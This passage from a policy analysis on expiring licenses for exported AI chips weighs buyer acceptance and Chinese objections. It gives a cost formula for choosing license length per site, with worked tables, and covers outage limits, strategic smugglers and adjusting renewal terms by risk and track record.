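The trade association's statement warns that rushing to require unproven security features "risks undermining global trust in American semiconductor technologies". The association was objecting to a bill that would require only ways to detect diversion. Buyers would presumably worry more about a chip whose license another country could let lapse, because a chip that is only tracked keeps working after a diplomatic quarrel.

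Chinese officials have already objected to controls inside chips. Nvidia published Reber's post after a Chinese regulator summoned the company over alleged security risks, according to MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025). Vietnam Star reports that officials also warned Nvidia against tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities". Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Beijing denounced the plan to add the three chip bills to the defense bill, calling the plan a threat to global supply chains.

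Dropping expiry would not satisfy Beijing, which also objects to tracking. The United States already bars its most advanced chips from China, so the sales at risk are mostly in other countries. Buyers there might choose Chinese chips, whose makers could advertise that their products never expire.

So far, some sellers and buyers seem willing to accept controls in exchange for access. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a hub in Malaysia, complained to Martin about the extra compliance work but said his company would adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if it helped customers get approved. Cloud providers in Southeast Asia must join a monitoring program to become official Nvidia partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Huizenga's amendment would ask Commerce whether chips with security mechanisms could go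 to more countries.

All these examples involve reporting, so they are weak evidence that buyers would accept expiry. A rough calculation suggests that many commercial buyers might accept it. Suppose a chip with an expiring license lasts five years, and the buyer sees a 2 percent chance each year that the issuer will cut it off for political reasons. The buyer expects to lose about 5 percent of the chip's working time, and should still prefer this chip to one that never expires but does 10 percent less work for the same price. If the chance is 10 percent each year, the expected loss is about 22 percent, and the buyer should choose the chip that never expires.

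A government would probably be more cautious than this, because a cutoff would stop all its chips at once, most likely during a crisis when it needed them. Its decision also depends on the quality of the alternatives, which may improve. Huizenga's amendment allows for that by requiring Commerce to assess foreign chips every year and letting it waive the Act's requirements if those requirements unduly burden American competitiveness. A law on operating licenses would need a similar provision even more.

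The fear of a political cutoff applies to any expiry date, but the length of the license affects how much damage a cutoff does. If one-year licenses were replaced every six months, a country refused renewal would have six months to negotiate or find other chips, compared with a few days under weekly licenses.

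## Choosing a duration for a given site

If the issuer can estimate in dollars both the cost of renewals and the harm from a smuggler's extra days of use, a short formula gives the best license length. Most of these figures are guesses, so the formula is more useful for comparing sites than for setting an exact number of days.

### Balancing renewals against exposure

Let c be the cost of renewing one chip's license, q the chance that somebody diverts the chip in a given year, and H the harm done on each day that a diverted chip runs. A license of T days needs 365/T renewals a year. It also adds T/2 days, on average, to the time a diverted chip keeps working. The yearly cost per chip is therefore:

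- Yearly cost = 365c/T + qHT/2

As the license gets longer, the cost of renewals falls and the cost of exposure rises. Their sum is lowest where the two are equal, which happens at:

- Best T = √(730c/(qH))

| Case | Cost per renewal (c) | Yearly chance of diversion (q) | Harm per day (H) | Best length | Yearly cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated renewal | $1 | 1 percent | $60 | 35 days | $21 |
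| Delivery by hand | $20 | 1 percent | $60 | 156 days | $94 |
| Harm 100 times larger | $1 | 1 percent | $6,000 | 3.5 days | $209 |

The $60 is a day's rent for a chip at $2.50 an hour, so it reflects only the market price of a smuggler's computing, with nothing added for danger. The cost of a renewal has to include failures. One dollar per renewal would cover one failure in every 60 renewals, if each failure stopped a chip for a day. A well-run automated site should have a much lower failure rate.

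Because of the square root, the best duration changes less than the inputs do. An issuer that underestimates the harm by a factor of four will choose a license twice as long as it should, and its yearly cost will be 25 percent above the minimum. In the automated case, any license between about 18 and 70 days long keeps the cost within 25 percent of the minimum, so the choice between 30 and 35 days makes little difference.

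Renewing early hardly changes the best length either. If owners renew two-thirds of the way through each license and the new license replaces the old one, the best length in the automated case is 37 days. The yearly cost rises to $30 because owners renew more often and a diverted chip's license has more time left when the issuer refuses to renew it.

When the issuer renews on request, the detection lag adds the same amount to exposure whatever the license length, so the formula leaves it out. In the automated case, a 200-day lag adds $120 a year to the cost of each chip (1 percent × $60 × 200). An issuer that learns of diversion in three days and one that needs 200 should therefore both choose 35-day licenses.

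That result shows that money is better spent on discovering diversions sooner than on shortening the license. Discovering them 10 days sooner saves $6 per chip per year. Cutting the license from 35 days to 15 also reduces exposure by 10 days and saves the same $6, but it adds about $14 in renewal costs.

Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, studied much the same tradeoff for computers that keep local copies of files from a central server. A lease lets a computer rely on its copy for a fixed term, during which nobody may change the file without that computer's approval. Short leases require frequent renewal requests, but with a long lease, a crashed computer can block everyone else's changes until the lease expires.

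Using measurements from one workstation, Gray and Cheriton (1989) found that a 10-second lease on cached files cut renewal traffic to a tenth of what it would be if the computer had to ask the server every time. The server's total load was within 5 percent of its load with leases that never expired, so longer leases would have saved little more. They recommended about 10 seconds.

Lengthening chip licenses has the same diminishing returns. Going from daily to weekly licenses saves 313 renewals a year, weekly to monthly saves another 40, and monthly to quarterly saves only eight. Gray and Cheriton also proposed that the server set a different term for each file and each computer, with longer terms for distant machines. But their model deals with accidents such as computer crashes, whereas a smuggler might choose the moment when a failure would do the most damage.

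### When renewal includes a check

If each renewal includes a check with catch rate p, the average exposure is T(1/p − 1/2) instead of T/2 plus the lag. The best length becomes:

- Best T = √(365c/(qH(1/p − 1/2)))

If each check catches a smuggler 20 percent of the time and misses are independent, the license duration in the automated case falls from 35 days to about 12. If each check catches a smuggler only 5 percent of the time, the duration falls to between five and six days. A weaker check requires shorter licenses because the issuer needs more attempts to catch the same smuggler.

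A 12-day license costs about $63 per chip per year, compared with $141 for renewal on request with a 200-day lag. The check would still be worthwhile if it raised the cost of each renewal to about $5, though the best license length would then be 26 days.

An automatic location test should cost much less than that. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that a network of servers for such tests would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, plus less than $1 million to develop the firmware. If a million chips were tested weekly, the network would cost 5 to 24 cents per test. Most of that cost is fixed, so it matters when deciding whether to run the tests at all, but not how often to run them.

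All of this assumes that the check's misses are independent. If a smuggler's method works every time, extra checks achieve nothing, and the best license length goes back to 35 days. An issuer that doesn't know which case applies can't tell whether 12 or 35 days is right, and should find out by having people repeatedly try to cheat the check.

### A minimum set by outages and a maximum set by misuse

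The formula averages over all failures and diversions, so it can give a license duration that would be disastrous in a particular case. A designer should therefore add two limits.

To survive a plausible outage, a license must last at least as long as the time between renewals plus the time needed to fix a failed renewal. For a four-day outage, the license must last 12 days if the owner renews it two-thirds of the way through its term, or five days if the owner renews it daily, which requires 365 renewals a year.

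The duration must also be short enough to prevent the use that the issuer fears most. For the example site of 10,000 H100-class chips, that use was a training run of 10^25 operations, which takes 29 days after about 30 days of transport and installation. Counting all 59 days is rather generous to the issuer. When the IAEA estimates how quickly a state could turn nuclear material into weapon parts, it leaves out transport time and assumes that the necessary facilities already exist and that the state has tested its processes. By that convention, the limit for the example site would be 29 days.

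The cautious figure applies when the chips don't have to move. For example, a host government might seize an isolated site with 10,000 of the faster B300 chips while the power is still on. Everybody would know immediately, but the government could start training the same day and finish in about 13 days, so the license must be shorter than that. When licenses arrive by courier, the site's staff need 7.5 days to notice and repair a failed renewal.

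A site can still meet both limits. A 12-day license renewed every four days always leaves at least eight days for repairs, and it runs out one day before the training run would finish. That one-day margin is thin, given how uncertain the training time is. At $800 per delivery, 91 deliveries a year cost $73,000, or about $7 per chip.

With 50,000 chips, the same run takes about 2.6 days, and no license length satisfies both limits. A license short enough to stop the run would shut the site down over an ordinary long weekend, so the designer has to change something else. A tested satellite link could reduce the repair time to 14 hours, which would allow a two-day license renewed daily. A four-day outage at the issuer would still stop every chip, though. Alternatively, the exporter could refuse to allow a site that large in a country that might seize it.

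*The Closing Window* (2026) recommends selling fewer chips directly to small buyers and instead offering them remote access to a few large data centers, which governments can track more easily. That makes smuggling harder, but it also concentrates chips at sites where a seizure would be most dangerous and the limit on license duration tightest. The advice is probably sound for countries that the issuer trusts not to seize the chips, but much less so for others.

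### What the formula gets wrong

The harm per chip-day is a guess, and nobody has a good way to improve it. If a misused model would do $10 billion of damage and takes 10,000 diverted chips 29 days to train, the damage is about $34,500 per chip-day. If one diverted chip in a hundred ends up in such a project, the average is $345 per diverted chip-day, and the best license length in the automated case is about two weeks. If the damage were $1 trillion, the best length would be a day and a half. Both damage figures are invented, and a reasonable person could defend either.

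The harm also varies over time. Most of the damage from a training run comes only if the run finishes, so cutting exposure from 300 days to 280 does almost nothing to reduce it. If the detection lag alone is longer than the training run, the issuer can't prevent the run by choosing a shorter license, and the case for short licenses rests on reducing the smaller, steadier harm of commercial use.

The chance of diversion is a little easier to estimate. If the stock were ten million chips, the estimate of 450,000 smuggled over two years would mean 2.25 percent a year, which gives a best license length of 23 days. But almost no owner is close to this average, because most would never sell a chip to a smuggler, while a front company intends to divert everything it buys.

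A more serious problem is that smugglers choose their targets. An issuer might estimate from past cases that a country has a diversion rate of 0.1 percent and give owners there 110-day licenses. Smugglers would notice the longer licenses and set up front companies in that country. If the diversion rate then rose to 2 percent, the best length would be 25 days. The issuer should therefore vary license lengths less between safe and risky places than past data suggest.

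Smugglers can also choose when to act. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) builds on a model by Dresher in which an inspector has fewer visits than there are time periods, and the party being inspected can count the visits already made. As long as visits remain, both sides do best by choosing at random when to act.

Suppose an issuer can make only one visit over two license periods, and a smuggler loses as much from being caught as he gains from succeeding. If the visit always comes in the same period, the smuggler diverts the chips in the other. The issuer does best to visit in the first period with a probability of one-third and otherwise save the visit for the second, because having a visit left still deters the smuggler. A formula that treats diversion as a random accident doesn't account for the smuggler choosing when to act.

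The formula also treats the chance of diversion as fixed, although shorter licenses should reduce it. A commercial buyer would earn back only about a fifth of a B300's cost during a 90-day license, so most would stop buying if they expected no renewal. The remaining buyers would want the chips for something other than profit. Shortening the license from a year to 90 days therefore probably helps more than the formula suggests, because it prevents many diversions altogether. Below 90 days, there are fewer smugglers left to deter, but each may be more dangerous.

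### Three sites compared

Despite those warnings, the formula can show how much sites differ. The comparison covers a large cloud company with a good connection, chips sold through a reseller in a country where diversion is common, and a small isolated laboratory. All three cases assume harm of $60 per day and renewal on request, at expiry.

| | Large connected cloud | Reseller's customers | Isolated laboratory |
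|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 10,000 | 500 | 40 |
| Cost per renewal, per chip | $0.10 | $1 | $20 |
| Yearly chance of diversion | 0.1 percent | 10 percent | 1 percent |
| Best length | 35 days | 11 days | 156 days |

The $20 is an $800 delivery divided among 40 chips. The diversion rates are guesses. The next table gives the yearly cost per chip for five license lengths, excluding the cost of the detection lag.

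| License | Large connected cloud | Reseller's customers | Isolated laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $37 | $368 | $7,300 |
| 7 days | $5 | $73 | $1,045 |
| 30 days | $2 | $102 | $252 |
| 90 days | $3 | $274 | $108 |
| 365 days | $11 | $1,096 | $130 |

For the cloud company, 30 days is the cheapest length in the table. If the issuer worries about somebody taking over the whole site and training on its H100-class chips, a 28-day license would stay under the 29-day limit at almost the same cost. Even weekly licenses would add only about $33,000 a year for all 10,000 chips, less than the site earns in an hour and a half. The more serious objection to weekly licenses is that they could stop a training job during a long outage.

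The reseller's customers should get weekly licenses, or perhaps ten-day ones. That breaks the rule about surviving a four-day outage, but the rule matters less here. With weekly licenses renewed three days early, such an outage costs an average of $7.50 per chip. If it happens once in ten years, that is 75 cents a year, much less than the $29 saved by not using 30-day licenses. The rule should be strict for hospitals and large training jobs, and looser for customers who can wait half a day.

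For these chips, the renewal check matters much more than the license's length. At a 10 percent diversion rate, a 200-day lag in detecting diversion costs $1,200 per chip per year, bringing the total with weekly licenses to $1,273. A check that catches 20 percent of diverted chips at each weekly renewal would reduce that total to $241, if its misses are independent from one renewal to the next.

The issuer also needs to know who has the chips. Avellar and Grunewald describe resellers as a scattered network of small firms around the world. Under current American rules, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know the reseller plans to divert the chips. An issuer could fill part of that gap by signing the first license only after the final customer has identified itself, and by requiring a new check whenever the chips change hands.

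Of the three sites, a one-year license is defensible only for the isolated laboratory. Its 40 chips of H100 speed would need about 20 years to perform 10^25 operations, so it is no danger by itself, and a smuggler would have to empty 250 laboratories like it to assemble the 10,000-chip cluster. Even so, 90 days is the better choice, because it limits the worst case and costs very little more than a year.

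An isolated site needs a long license when it has few chips to share the cost of a courier. An isolated site with 10,000 chips pays only about 8 cents per chip for the same delivery, and its best license length is 10 days.

### Changing the length over time

An issuer can change the license length over a chip's life. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests introducing licenses for chips exported to countries with a heightened risk of theft or re-export, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would let officials approve or deny each renewal based on the current level of risk. Issuers could use the same information about risk to set the length of the next license.

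The case for short licenses is strongest just after installation. In the known smuggling cases, dishonest buyers usually moved the servers soon after getting them. A location test also cannot work while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, as Avellar and Grunewald point out. A short first license therefore forces a test soon after the chips start running.

Suppose the diversion rate is equivalent to 12 percent a year in the first three months and 0.5 percent a year after that. If each renewal costs $1, the best license length is 10 days at first and 49 days later, which takes about 44 renewals over five years. A single length chosen for the average risk would be 34 days and take 54 renewals. Using two lengths instead of one reduces both the renewals and the exposure by about 18 percent. This schedule would also fit on a chip with 100 spare fuses, provided the owner seldom restarts the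 chip.

Short licenses may suit a new site at first, because a failed renewal in the first weeks does less harm than one in the middle of a big training job, and the owner can rehearse renewals while installation is still going on. The argument for starting with long licenses is that new sites have the least practice at renewing.

Research and practice in other fields support giving longer licenses to owners with a clean record. *State-Dependent Enforcement to Foster the Adoption of New Technologies* describes Harrington's 1988 result that regulators can enforce rules more efficiently if they base surveillance on past compliance. A violation then brings years of closer scrutiny as well as a fine. The IAEA applies the same idea when it sets longer detection goals for trusted states.

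How much a clean record should count again depends on whether misses are independent. Suppose 5 percent of new owners are dishonest and each check exposes 20 percent of them. If misses are independent, only 0.6 percent of the owners remaining after ten clean checks are dishonest, and the issuer can make their licenses three times as long. If four-fifths of the dishonest owners have a method that always fools the checks, 4 percent of the remaining owners are still dishonest, which justifies licenses only 11 percent longer. The issuer should therefore give substantial credit for ten unannounced visits at which randomly chosen chips signed a fresh number, but almost none for ten audits of the kind that the Super Micro replicas were built to fool.

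A patient smuggler could also behave well for two years to earn a long license and then sell everything at once. So even the best record should not extend a license beyond the limit set by the most feared use, or end inspections. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2018), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, modeled a regulator who inspects firms at a cost and wants them all to keep making an effort. The best policy randomly inspects only firms that have not been inspected recently. Under a similar rule, a chip owner who had just passed an inspection would be exempt from inspection only for a while.

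After an alert, such as a failed location test, the issuer can sign a short license instead of refusing renewal. If one alert in 20 is real, refusing renewal for a week costs honest owners an average of $399 per flagged chip. Renewing for a week allows an average of $21 of harm per flagged chip, assuming a diverted chip does $60 of harm a day. Refusal is the better choice only if a diverted chip does more than $1,140 of harm a day. For most alerts, then, a one-week license and a quick investigation make more sense than a shutdown.

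Investigators could demand the chip itself. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking owners to ship randomly chosen chips to a nearby American embassy, consulate or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. They argue that the burden would be small, because one study of a large GPU fleet found that operators already replace about nine chips in every 2,000 each year. Operators of isolated sites that do secret work might refuse to let a chip leave the building, and those sites would need a visit instead.

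An alert cannot shorten a license the chip already holds, so an issuer that expects to rely on alerts should make its ordinary licenses shorter than the formula gives.

A sudden switch to weekly licenses also warns a smuggler that the issuer suspects something. The issuer could hide its suspicions by also giving weekly licenses to some randomly chosen sites it doesn't suspect. At an automated site, three extra renewals in a month would cost at most a few dollars per chip.
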